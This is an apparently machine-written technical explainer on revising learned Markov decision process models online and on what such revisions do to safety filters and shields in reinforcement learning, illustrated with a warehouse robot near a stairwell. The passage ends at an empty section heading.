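# Updating a learned Markov decision process model online, and what this does to safety filters built on it

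## Markov decision processes, learned models and safety filters

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent acting repeatedly in an environment that responds partly by chance. It lists the possible states and the actions open to the agent, and gives the probability of each next state and the reward for each action. Researchers use MDPs to model problems such as driving, medical treatment, emergency response and investment. In most real problems nobody knows the probabilities beforehand, so the agent, or the software around it, estimates them from experience and may keep revising the estimate while the agent works. Many systems also have a safety filter, which checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces any that look too dangerous. Engineers often compute the filter from the same estimate. When the estimate changes, the set of permitted actions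 can change too, and a guarantee that held under the old estimate may not hold under the new one.

### States, actions and values

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the current state is assumed to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. Whoever builds the model must choose states that satisfy this assumption. For example, if a robot's wheels lose grip as they wear, the state should include wheel wear. Otherwise, the environment's rules will appear to change.

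A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes at random. The value of a policy from state s is the total reward it brings on average from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, rₜ is the reward t steps ahead, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. In reinforcement learning, an agent searches for a high-value policy by trying actions and observing the states and rewards that follow.

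Q-learning, a standard method, learns without estimating any probabilities. It keeps a score for each action in each state and adjusts the score after every step. Model-based learning instead estimates the MDP itself. The transition model gives the estimated probability of each next state after each action in each state. The reward model gives an estimated reward for each action in each state, or a distribution over possible reward functions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents use such models to generate simulated experience, so that learning takes fewer real trials, or to look ahead before each move. A safety filter can also use a learned model, even if the agent itself is not model-based. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) pairs a Q-learning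 agent with a filter that depends on a learned transition model.

### A robot, two routes and a stairwell

In this example, a warehouse robot carries parcels to a packing bench. Each trip starts at a fork between a long, safe route round the building and a short route past the open top of a stairwell. Each time the robot takes the short route, it falls with probability p, which is unknown.

The MDP for this problem has three states: the fork, the bench and the foot of the stairs. The robot has two actions at the fork. The long route leads to the bench with probability 1. The short route leads to the bench with probability 1 − p and to the foot of the stairs with probability p. The only unknown in the transition model is p, so learning the model means estimating p.

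Suppose a quick delivery by the short route earns a reward of S, a slow one by the long route earns L, and a fall incurs a penalty of C. If p is the probability of a fall on the short route, a robot that maximises expected reward takes that route whenever (1 − p)S − pC > L. The highest fall risk it accepts could be 1% or 30%, depending on the values chosen for S, L and C. Raising C discourages risky choices, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) points out that penalties do not guarantee that the agent will never choose an unsafe action. So the warehouse adds a safety filter that permits the short route only if p is at most 5% and otherwise sends the robot the long way. The filter does not use rewards, so revising the reward model can change which route the robot proposes, but only revising the transition model can change which routes the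 filter permits.

The example is simple but close to ones in the literature. One of the environments in which Brorholt and colleagues test their method is a "crossroads", where the agent commits to one of two roads for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but carries a risk of slipping at every step.

The 5% limit applies to one trip. Over many trips at that level of risk, the chance of at least one fall rises far above 5%. More elaborate filters have the same problem. Koenighofer and colleagues favour a rule that permits an action if the agent could still keep its future risk low enough afterwards, but they concede that an agent may take the permitted risk at every step and so exceed the limit overall. How much that matters depends on the stakes. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) write in *The Safety Filter* that rare failures may be acceptable in a robot vacuum cleaner,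 whereas in driving even a near-zero probability of failure can be a serious practical problem.

### Where the filter sits

Hsu and colleagues define a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and, when necessary, modifies the intended action to prevent a catastrophic failure. Most commonly, the filter sits between the agent and the environment. The agent proposes an action, the filter passes it on or substitutes another, and the environment returns the new state and reward to the agent. The filter can also act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of allowed actions. Koenighofer and colleagues call the first arrangement post-shielding and the second pre-shielding.

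Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing agent, but it requires keeping track of which action the agent actually took. If the robot proposes the short route and the filter sends it the long way, the learning algorithm has to credit the resulting reward to the long route. Otherwise the robot learns that the short route is slow. The same mistake would corrupt the transition model, which would count every diverted trip as a safe trip past the stairwell.

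A safety filter needs a safe set, which contains the states from which, according to its model, it can keep the system safe. If it only checked whether the next state was a failure, it would often act too late. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Finding some safe set is usually easy. The same review gives the example of a robot that never moves, which stays in a safe set but would not satisfy some customers. It is harder to find a safe set large enough for useful work. A good filter intervenes only when an action would take the system out of that set.

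According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in physical systems, an effective filter must also meet control deadlines, use sufficiently fresh estimates of the state, and have a feasible alternative to substitute. A fresh state estimate does not guarantee an up-to-date model. The warehouse robot's sensors may locate it to the centimetre even when its estimate of p is badly off.

### Shielding, briefly

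A shield is a safety filter, computed from an MDP or a similar formal model, that gives the allowed actions in each state. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015 for reactive systems, meaning controllers that respond continually to inputs. In 2017, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which appeared at a conference in 2018. They computed the shield before learning began, using a coarse abstraction of how the environment behaves and a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. Around the same time, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer developed a related method with a theorem prover.

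Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres a second. To spare the valve, the controller must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with nothing running out. The shield therefore plans ahead, as the drone example requires, but it relies on the inflow never exceeding 2 litres a second. If a new pump delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102, and the tank overflows even though the shield has worked as designed. The correctness proof still holds, because it covers the shielded system only until the environment does something the abstraction ruled out.

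That first kind of shield blocks any action after which the environment could force a failure, however improbable. In many settings it would block nearly everything, so researchers turned to probabilistic shields, which tolerate a stated level of risk, as the robot's filter does. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, in general, no shield can keep the overall risk under the limit without interfering with at least one safe policy. This is because the overall risk depends on every course events might have taken, and a shield can only use information about the one they did take.

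Most of this work assumed that the model was known. Brorholt and colleagues object that in typical applications of reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities are not known in advance. Their shield, which they recompute from a learned model, is part of a newer line of research.

### The environment, the estimate and the filter

Once the model is learned, the environment, the model's estimates and the filter can change at different times. In the warehouse, the environment includes the true value of p, which changes if a cleaner waxes the floor or a carpenter puts up a rail. The estimate of p changes when the software adds new trips to its records. The filter changes when a person or program recomputes which routes are open. The cleaner may come on Sundays, the estimate may change after every trip, and the operators may recompute the filter only at the end of the month. A filter is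 stale if it is still in use and the estimate or the environment has changed since it was computed.

An environment is stationary if its true transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and non-stationary otherwise. Standard MDPs assume a stationary environment. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) notes that earlier work on continual learning mostly treats change as a series of abrupt switches between tasks. The paper instead studies gradual drift influenced by a quantity that the agent never observes. For a wheeled robot, newly applied floor wax is an abrupt change, and wheel wear is a gradual one.

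A fixed model is a learned model whose estimates somebody has frozen before use; an evolving model is one that new observations continue to revise during use. Schoellig and colleagues describe the same contrast as offline and online learning. They add that updating at every step can cost too much computing time, so some methods revise the model only when a trigger indicates that it is no longer accurate enough. Whether the model is fixed or evolving has nothing to do with whether the environment is stationary, and all four combinations occur:

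| | Fixed model | Evolving model |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary environment | The estimate of p is as wrong on the last day as on the first. | New trips past the stairwell, if the filter allows any, tend to bring the estimate closer to p. |
| Non-stationary environment | The estimate describes the stairwell as it was when the data came in. | The estimate follows p with a delay, because old trips still weigh in it. |

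*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for simulating changing environments, separates the environment from a monitor that detects change and an updater that revises the agent's transition model. A monitor may detect a change without being able to revise anything. In the paper's running example, an agent on a frozen lake moves in its intended direction with a certain probability, which drops when the ice becomes more slippery. The agent may be told the new probability, only that it has changed, or nothing at all.

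Without notice of changes to the floor, a rise in the estimate of p is hard to interpret. Suppose the robot falls several times in one week and the estimate goes up. Perhaps p was always that high and the early trips were lucky, in which case the old records are still good evidence and belong in the estimate. Or perhaps somebody waxed the floor, and the old records describe conditions that no longer exist. The revised estimate may be the same in both cases, even though the old records should be treated differently.

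Recomputing the filter can also change the agent's decision problem even if the environment stays the same, because the filter and environment together act as one MDP for the agent. Koenighofer and colleagues observe that learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge behind a shield, as long as the shield's corrections and restrictions do not change over time. For example, when the operators reopen the short route, the robot faces a new decision problem even though the stairs have not changed.

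A filter's guarantee holds only relative to the model behind it. Heck and colleagues write that a shield makes decisions safe "within the assumed model". The warehouse rule refers to p, but the filter can test only an estimate of p or a range around it. If the estimate is 3% and the true value is 8%, the filter opens the short route even though it has computed everything correctly. Revising the model can improve the estimate, but the earlier guarantee applied to the old model. After a revision, an open route may close, and a state may drop out of the safe set while the robot is in it.

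## How transition and reward estimates are revised from new observations

The easiest way to estimate p, the warehouse robot's risk of falling on the short route, is to count falls. Counting works for any MDP whose states and actions are few enough to list in a table. Problems with continuous states need other kinds of model, which can generalise between similar situations but may lose what they learned earlier.

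### Counting transitions

After each step, the software records the state s, the action a that the agent actually took, the next state s′ and the reward r. It adds one to N(s, a, s′), the number of times that action has led from s to s′, and one to N(s, a), the number of times the agent has taken the action there. Then it recomputes the probabilities for that state and action and leaves the rest of the table alone. The most direct estimate is the observed frequency:

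P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

If the robot has fallen twice in 100 crossings, the estimate of p, the probability of a fall per crossing, is 2%. One more safe crossing lowers it to 1.98%, and one more fall raises it to 2.97%.

Counting each crossing as a separate trial relies on the Markov assumption. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, cut recorded journeys into single steps on that basis. If the state leaves out wheel wear, the count combines the risk for a robot with new wheels and the risk for one with worn wheels.

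Frequencies are also unreliable when the counts are small. After ten safe crossings, the estimate of p is zero, and a filter with a 5% threshold allows the short route. But if the true value of p is 8%, ten safe crossings in a row happen 43% of the time.

### Adding a prior

Bayesian methods reduce such jumps by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown probabilities. For an action, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αᵢ for each possible next state i. The larger αᵢ is relative to the other parameters, the more probable next state i is under the prior. If next state i has occurred Nᵢ times, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is also a Dirichlet, with parameters αᵢ + Nᵢ. The prior therefore acts like imaginary observations made before the real ones.

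A filter or planner often needs a single number, so the software has to summarise the posterior. It can take the mean, (αᵢ + Nᵢ) / Σⱼ(αⱼ + Nⱼ), or the mode, which is the most probable set of values. Brorholt and colleagues use the mode in one version of their shield and give every outcome the same prior weight w:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (N(s, a, s′) + w − 1) / (N(s, a) + k(w − 1))

With w = 1, the estimate is the observed frequency, so 2 falls in 100 crossings give 2%. With w = 10, the prior adds nine imaginary falls and nine imaginary safe crossings to the robot's record, which raises the estimate to 11/118, or 9.3%. The 5% filter therefore allows the route under the first prior and blocks it under the second, although the robot's experience is the same.

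| Prior weight w | No crossings yet | 2 falls in 100 | 20 falls in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no estimate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 9.3% | 2.8% |

The prior's influence fades as data accumulate, though sometimes slowly. With w = 10 and a steady 2% rate of falls, the estimate drops below 5% after about 270 crossings. Even a robot that never fell would need 162 crossings. A safety filter that initially blocks crossings may never allow enough of them for the estimate to drop that far.

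With two outcomes, an equal prior makes the filter more cautious by pulling the estimate of p towards 50%, but with more outcomes it can make the filter less cautious. Suppose an engineer replaces the single outcome "reaches the bench" with 99 outcomes, one for each spot where the parcel might land. The same prior, now spread over 100 possible next states, pulls the probability of a fall towards 1%. With w = 10, a robot that fell 8 times in 100 crossings would get an estimate of 17/1,000, or 1.7%, and the filter would open the route. Whether a prior weight is safe therefore depends on how finely the model divides up the outcomes.

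Engineers with relevant experience can instead use an unequal prior, such as one based on falls at similar stairwells. They must also decide how many observations that experience is worth. Suilen and colleagues' method accepts a range for this number and uses it to widen the interval estimates when new data contradict the prior.

Neither the frequency nor the Dirichlet posterior depends on the order of events, so two falls last year count as much as two falls this morning. This equal weighting suits a stationary environment but not a changing one, so methods for changing environments discount or discard old data.

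### Averaging rewards

The software can estimate a reward by keeping a running mean. When an action brings reward r and the agent has now taken it N times in that state, the update is:

R̂ ← R̂ + (r − R̂) / N

The result equals the average of all rewards so far, without storing them. Suppose a quick delivery earns the robot 10, a slow one earns 6 and a fall earns −500. After 98 safe crossings, the mean reward for the short route is 10. If the robot falls on the next trip, the mean drops to 10 − 510/99, or about 4.8, and a robot that maximises the estimated reward will now propose the long route. But falls have occurred on only about 1% of trips by the short route, so the filter still permits it.

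A Bayesian reward model keeps a distribution over possible values of the average reward instead of a single estimate, so a planner can account for how much the estimate could still change. Both kinds of model assume the recorded reward is correct, which is risky if the agent can influence the record. This risk does not arise in much of the experimental work, because the researchers supply the reward function and the agent learns only the transitions.

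### A bridge that the software learns to maintain

In civil engineering, *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) uses Dirichlet updates to plan the upkeep of a simulated railway bridge, modeled on the Hörnefors bridge in Sweden. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical object that is kept up to date with sensor data. This one has 37 states: no damage, or one of six levels of damage in one of six regions. At each step the software can do nothing, restrict the bridge to light trains, order a minor repair or order a complete one. The reward is 30 points for open traffic, 18 for restricted traffic, −75 for a minor repair and −250 for a complete repair. Damage has a separate penalty, which rises to 250 points when the loss of stiffness reaches 80%, the level that represents collapse.

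Estimating each state separately would have needed a lot of data, so Varetti and colleagues pooled the observations. For three of the four actions, they learned only the probability that damage shifts by zero, one or two levels, whatever the starting level. For doing nothing, the prior was a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 7 and 4. If damage then grows by one level, the second parameter increases to 8, and the mean probability of one-level growth rises from 33% to 36%. After each update, the software recomputed the maintenance plan for the rest of the bridge's life.

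The researchers compared this evolving model with a fixed one, whose plan they computed once from the prior. Over 100 simulated runs of 60 steps each, the evolving model earned 17% more reward. The bridge did not fail with either model. The two tracked damage about equally well, with accuracies of 93.6% and 93.15%. This is expected, because learning changed the transition model and not the neural networks that infer damage from vibrations. Those networks classified 91.39% of test cases correctly. Since the transition counts come from inferred states, a misclassified state can add a transition that never happened.

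The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting estimates. For doing nothing, the prior gave average probabilities of 48%, 33% and 19% to growth of zero, one and two levels. The simulator used about 45%, 36% and 18%, plus a small extra drift, so there was little to learn. The gap was much wider for minor repairs, where the prior gave a two-level improvement a 41% chance and the simulator about 75%. Much of the 17% gain probably came from learning that minor repairs work better than the prior implied. Varetti and colleagues add that a fixed plan can let the bridge collapse if its prior is far enough from the truth. That did not happen in these 100 runs, so the comparison is evidence of better planning but doesn't show greater safety.

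The dynamics of the simulated bridge also stay fixed throughout the experiment, so it tests learning about a stationary environment. The bridge deteriorates, but its condition is part of the state, and the probabilities of deterioration do not change. The paper describes the method as able to track changing dynamics too, but leaves time-varying deterioration rates to future work.

### Recomputing values and plans

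Updating the model does not by itself change what an agent does. The planner must also recompute the values of states and the best action in each. The classic method is value iteration, which applies the following rule to every state and repeats until the values settle:

V(s) ← maxₐ [R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states. A change in an estimate takes more than one sweep to spread backwards through the states. If the estimate of p rises, the first sweep lowers the value of the fork, the second lowers the value of the aisle that leads to the fork, and so on. With S states and A actions, a sweep can take up to S × S × A multiplications. This is little computation for 37 states, so Varetti and colleagues could replan at every step, working backwards from the end of the bridge's life.

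Suilen and colleagues warn that optimal policies are highly sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. With the rewards above, the robot prefers the short route only while p is below 4/510, or about 0.78%, so revising the estimate from 0.7% to 0.9% sends it the other way round the building. A shield needs a similar calculation, using the probability of staying safe instead of the reward.

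For larger problems, Dyna, which Richard Sutton described in 1991, uses less computation and updates the plan more gradually. In its simplest form, Dyna-Q, the agent takes a real step, adjusts its score for that action as in Q-learning, and stores the outcome in its model. It then simulates a fixed number of steps with the model and adjusts the scores for those too. Each real step therefore requires a fixed amount of computation, and the plan comes to reflect the model over time.

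*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses a version that stores only the latest reward and next state for each action. That works in a deterministic world, where the same action always has the same result. It would work badly at the stairwell, because after one fall the model would predict a fall on every crossing, and after the next safe crossing it would predict none.

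Jin and colleagues note that even in simple grid worlds, Dyna-Q needs many training steps to update its model after a small change, such as a shifted obstacle, and often follows a poor route until then. Their method replans locally when the agent's intended course fails a safety check for the next few steps. It copies the scores for the states within reach and improves only those, using simulations that include the filter's corrections. In their gridworld tests, looking a few steps ahead was often enough to find the best path. The safety check relies on a separately supplied list of possible transitions and a fallback controller, so errors in the learned model delay the agent but do not weaken the safety guarantee.

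### The cost of one changed entry

A way to update values after one entry changes, without recomputing all of them, would let planners and filters keep pace with the model. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) examines how much computation such a shortcut could save. In its setting, an adversary repeatedly picks one state and action and moves some probability from one next state to another. After each change, an algorithm must report roughly how much reward the best policy can earn over H steps. The algorithm knows exactly what has changed, so the difficulty is purely computational, and it is the same whether the environment changed or the estimate improved.

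Papadimitriou and Peng proved that, in the worst case, processing each change to the model takes time close to S × A × H. For a warehouse with 10,000 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 100 steps, that is about 4 million operations for a single altered entry. The bound applies even to an algorithm that only has to distinguish a best value of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100, so accepting a rough answer would not help. They concluded that solving the model again from scratch might be preferable to updating the existing solution.

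The theorem depended on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the conjecture that no algorithm can solve large logic problems of a type called k-SAT much faster than by trying every combination of true and false. Earlier work had shown that, if the hypothesis is true, no fast algorithm can take two large collections of sets and decide whether some set in the second lies entirely inside a set in the first, or whether all the overlaps are tiny. Papadimitriou and Peng wrote the first collection into the transitions of an MDP and fed in the second as a series of small changes, so that the best achievable reward became high if a set in the second collection lay inside one in the first. A fast way of updating values would therefore have solved the set problem fast too, contradicting the hypothesis.

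Lance Fortnow's October 2026 post *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that on October 26 OpenAI released a machine-checked proof, found by its AI, that refutes the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis and therefore the strong version too. Anthropic posted another refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. The lower bound has therefore lost its support. However, its proof only shows how to turn a fast way of updating MDPs into a fast way of solving the set problem, so a better algorithm for logic problems does not provide a fast way of updating MDPs. Whether a general shortcut exists is an open question again.

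A second result in the paper does not depend on the hypothesis. When the only change is a new action, an algorithm can update the approximate value in time that depends on the horizon and the required accuracy but not on the number of states. This result applies to an agent that is still discovering which actions it can take. It does not cover the warehouse, where the software revises the probability attached to an action already in the model.

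### When no state comes up twice

Counting fails when states are continuous. If the robot's state includes its position to the millimetre and its exact speed, the robot will almost never be in the same state twice, so nearly every count will be zero or one. The model has to predict what will happen in one state from what happened in similar ones.

A Gaussian process does this with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the assumed similarity between two inputs. Suppose the software has observed outcomes y at n inputs, with measurement noise of variance σ². Write K for the matrix of similarities among those inputs and k(x) for the similarities between them and a new input x. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction at x and its variance are:

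m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

For example, a Gaussian process could predict how far a robot's wheels slip at each point along an aisle. Let the prior variance be 1, the noise variance 0.25, and the kernel similarity 0.61 at a distance of one metre and 0.01 at three metres. Suppose the robot then slips 2 centimetres at one spot. The predicted slip becomes 1.6 centimetres at that spot, 0.97 one metre away and 0.02 three metres away. The variance falls to 0.2 at the spot and 0.71 one metre away, but remains close to 1 three metres away. The kernel therefore determines how far the update spreads, and high variance shows where the model still lacks data.

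This method depends on a suitable kernel. A kernel that assumes smooth variation may work for slippery floors but fail at the top of a staircase, where the risk jumps within a few centimetres. Large datasets are also a problem, because the work in the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the work.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, keep the cost of each update constant with a related method. They convert every state and action into a long list of fixed features φ and fit a linear model W from those features to the change in state, y. The best weights have a closed form:

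W = (A + I/λ)⁻¹ B, where A = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ

Here λ controls how strongly the method keeps the weights small. A and B are running sums that serve the same purpose as the counts in a table. Each new observation adds to them and nothing is subtracted, so the order of the data doesn't affect this solution. Each observation activates only a few features, so the software saves time by updating only those features' weights, which gives a close approximation.

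Liu and colleagues prove that the model's accumulated error stays close to that of the best fixed set of weights, provided that new observations are similar enough to earlier ones and other conditions hold. This guarantee is valuable if a single set of rules explains all the data, but if the rules change, even the best fixed weights may be poor.

### Neural world models and forgetting

Most large systems use a neural network that predicts the next state, and often the reward, which researchers call a world model. Training revises its weights θ by small steps that reduce the prediction error L on a batch of data:

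θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The number η sets the size of the step, and ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest. In a table, an observation at the stairwell changes only the stairwell's entries, but a network uses the same weights for many situations, so a step that improves predictions in one aisle can worsen them in another. If the new batches contain no data from that other aisle, there is no error signal to correct the damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

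Liu and colleagues measured the effect by training agents to control a simulated robot arm on six tasks in turn, including opening a door, pressing a button and closing a tap. They arranged the objects in a circle around the arm so that one set of physical rules covered every task. The agents received the reward function for each task and learned only the transitions. After the last task, Liu and colleagues tested each agent on all six and averaged the results over seven runs.

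| How the world model learned | Average success on all six tasks |
|---|---|
| Network trained only on the current task | 24.9% |
| Network with penalties for changing important weights | 40.0% |
| Network that also replayed a stored sample of old data | 61.8% |
| Network retrained on all past data | 73.1% |
| Running sums and least squares | 72.9% |

The physics did not change in this experiment. The first network got worse at opening doors because doors had stopped appearing in its training data. Forgetting is a third reason for a model to change, besides learning more about a fixed world and tracking a world that has changed, and it is the most awkward of the three for a safety filter. If a robot spent a month in another part of the warehouse, a network trained only on recent trips could lose its estimate of the risk at the stairwell, and a filter recomputed from that network could let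 the robot go there.

Replay, which mixes old observations into the new training data, is the most common defence against forgetting. Its success depends on which observations the software keeps. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) modifies DreamerV3, an agent that learns its policy from imaginary experience generated by its world model. DreamerV3 normally keeps only the most recent observations. *ARROW* leaves the memory the same size but reserves half of it, about 262,000 observations, for a random sample of all the agent's observations so far.

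Standard DreamerV3 and a modified version, ARROW, were each trained on six Atari games in sequence. Scores were scaled so that random play is 0 and the level reached by training on one game alone is 1. At the end of the sequence, DreamerV3 had an average score of −0.029, no better than random play, and ARROW had 0.553. Between the end of each game's own training and the end of the sequence, scores fell by an average of 2.263 for DreamerV3 and 0.115 for ARROW. These figures are medians over five runs.

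ARROW forgot much less than DreamerV3, but it learned new games somewhat more slowly than an agent starting from scratch, while DreamerV3 learned them faster. As the share of old data rose from 25% to 75%, forgetting fell from 0.341 to 0.019 and learning of new games slowed further. With the games in reverse order, ARROW still forgot much less, but DreamerV3 was now the one that learned new games more slowly, so the tradeoff depends partly on the order of the games.

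Game scores measure how well an agent plays but not whether its world model is still accurate. Alyahya and colleagues suggest that their method preserves the model's accuracy. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested the policy and the world model separately, using a DreamerV3 agent on small grid-world puzzles. Without replay, the agent's score on its first task fell from 0.96 to 0, 0.27 and 0.12 in three runs after it had learned a second task. With a memory that kept everything, the agent learned four tasks in sequence but still lost much of its skill at one of them, scoring 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. The policy had deteriorated on that task, but the world model could still tell success from failure as well as it had just after learning it.

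Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy, on imaginary experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to restore the lost skill in all three runs, but imitating the best imaginary attempts restored it every time. The puzzles were small and the runs few, but the result is mildly encouraging for filters, because one computed from a well-replayed world model might still work after the policy gets worse, though it would have to block more of the agent's proposed actions.

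A world model of this kind translates camera images into an internal code, and Nijjer also found that this code kept shifting during training, even with full replay. Parts of the agent that trained alongside the model adapted to the shift, while a frozen part gradually lost its ability to interpret the code. A safety filter that takes this code as input and stays frozen while the model learns would probably have the same problem, even if the model had forgotten nothing.

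A better description of the state would make some revisions unnecessary. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained models in one room of a four-room grid world and tested them without updates in the other rooms, where the same rules of movement applied. Models that received the agent's coordinates made larger errors in the new rooms, especially far outside the range of coordinates seen in training. Models that received the distances to nearby obstacles lost much less accuracy, and models with both kinds of input fell in between. The coordinate-based models would have had to relearn rules they had in effect already learned. A monitor that tracks only prediction errors could flag a move to another room as a change in the rules of movement.

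A table of counts shows how much evidence supports each entry. For example, 2 falls in 100 crossings is better evidence than none in 3. A neural network's prediction doesn't include such a count. Researchers can estimate the error of a learned world model, but Delgrange (2026) argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current estimates are often static and assume a fixed distribution of data or full exploration. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but the model's training data didn't include the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimate along with the model, so that a verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data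 about it.

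## Uncertainty bounds that stay valid under repeated updating

A filter that compares a single estimate with a limit ignores how far off the estimate may be. If the warehouse robot falls twice in 100 crossings, its estimated risk is 2%, well under the 5% limit. But if the true risk were 6%, about one in 18 runs of 100 crossings would still have two or fewer falls.

The danger grows with the number of actions, because the filter allows those whose records happen to look good. If a robot has crossed each of 100 stairwells ten times, and each has a true risk of 8% per crossing, about 43 would have a clean record, and the filter would open them all.

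*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compared shields computed from observed frequencies with shields computed from ranges of probabilities. The experiments used two versions of each of three simulated environments, including a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. With small to moderate samples, the frequency-based shields often missed the required probability of safety, although their agents often earned high rewards. The range-based shields met the requirement but earned less until the samples grew. In one Pac-Man version, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each measured safety rate came from only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the rates are rough. A stronger reason to use ranges is the paper's proof that a range-based shield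 meets the safety requirement whenever the true probabilities lie inside the ranges.

### Interval MDPs and the width of a range

An interval MDP gives each unknown transition probability as a range. It represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie inside the ranges and add up to 1 for each action. The range for p describes ignorance about the stairwell, while p itself describes chance, so more crossings narrow the range without making the stairs safer. Before any data arrive, Suilen and colleagues give every possible transition a range from just above 0 to just below 1, and every impossible one a probability of exactly 0.

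A standard way to compute the range uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose the robot makes N independent crossings with the same risk p, and somebody fixed N beforehand. If p̂ is the observed share of falls, then for any margin ε:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error rate δ and solving for ε gives the half-width of the interval, where log is the natural logarithm:

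ε = √(log(2/δ) / (2N))

With probability at least 1 − δ, p lies within ε of p̂. For 100 crossings and δ = 0.05, ε is 13.6 percentage points, so two falls give a range from 0 to 15.6%. Halving ε takes four times the data. If the robot keeps falling on 2% of crossings, the upper end of the range drops to the 5% limit after about 2,050 crossings, when ε is 3 points.

A model usually has many unknown probabilities, and the filter's guarantee requires all their ranges to be right at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one range is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities. So with k unknown transitions, the software allows each an error rate of δ/k, and the half-width becomes √(log(2k/δ) / (2N)). The half-width grows slowly with k because k is inside the logarithm. With 10,000 unknown transitions, the half-width after 100 samples rises from 13.6 points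 to 25.4, and a half-width of 3 points takes about 7,200 samples of each action instead of 2,050.

Hoeffding's inequality also covers rewards if the half-width is multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. After 100 crossings of the short route, where a delivery earns 10 and a fall −500, the average reward is uncertain by 69 points either way, while the two routes differ by only 4 points when nobody falls. When the rewards for each outcome are known, putting the range for p into the reward formula is far better than estimating the average reward directly.

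The inequality is loose for rare events because it allows for as much random variation as a fair coin has. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used, is calculated from the exact probability of each possible number of falls. For two falls in 100 crossings, it runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. If the observed fall rate stays at 2%, the upper end drops below 5% after just over 200 crossings.

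### Two readings of the same range

When the risk of the short route is between 0 and 15.6% and the limit is 5%, the filter's decision depends on which end of the range it uses. A robust filter uses the upper end and blocks the route, while an optimistic filter uses the lower end and allows it. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action with a risk between 10% and 30% and a limit of 20%, which a robust shield blocks and an optimistic one allows. With no data, a robust filter blocks every uncertain action and an optimistic filter allows them all.

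If an action has several possible outcomes, the worst-case probabilities must each stay within their range and add up to 100%. Suppose a crossing ends at the bench with a probability of 80% to 95%, against a railing with 4% to 15%, or in a fall to the foot of the stairs with 1% to 8%. The software first assigns each outcome its lower bound, for a total of 85%. It then distributes the remaining 15%, starting with the most dangerous outcome. The fall rises to its maximum of 8%, the railing rises to 12%, and the bench stays at 80%. Starting with the safest outcome instead gives the best case, with 95% for the bench, 4% for the railing and 1% for the fall. Repeating the calculation backwards through the states gives the highest and lowest risk over many steps.

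Alarms can also use the worst case over the model's ranges. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) consider a plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it, where cameras report the vehicles' positions imperfectly. Their monitor reports the highest risk under any model inside the ranges. If the true model is inside them, the reported risk is never lower than what an ideal monitor would report from the same camera data.

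### Why repeated checking breaks the guarantee

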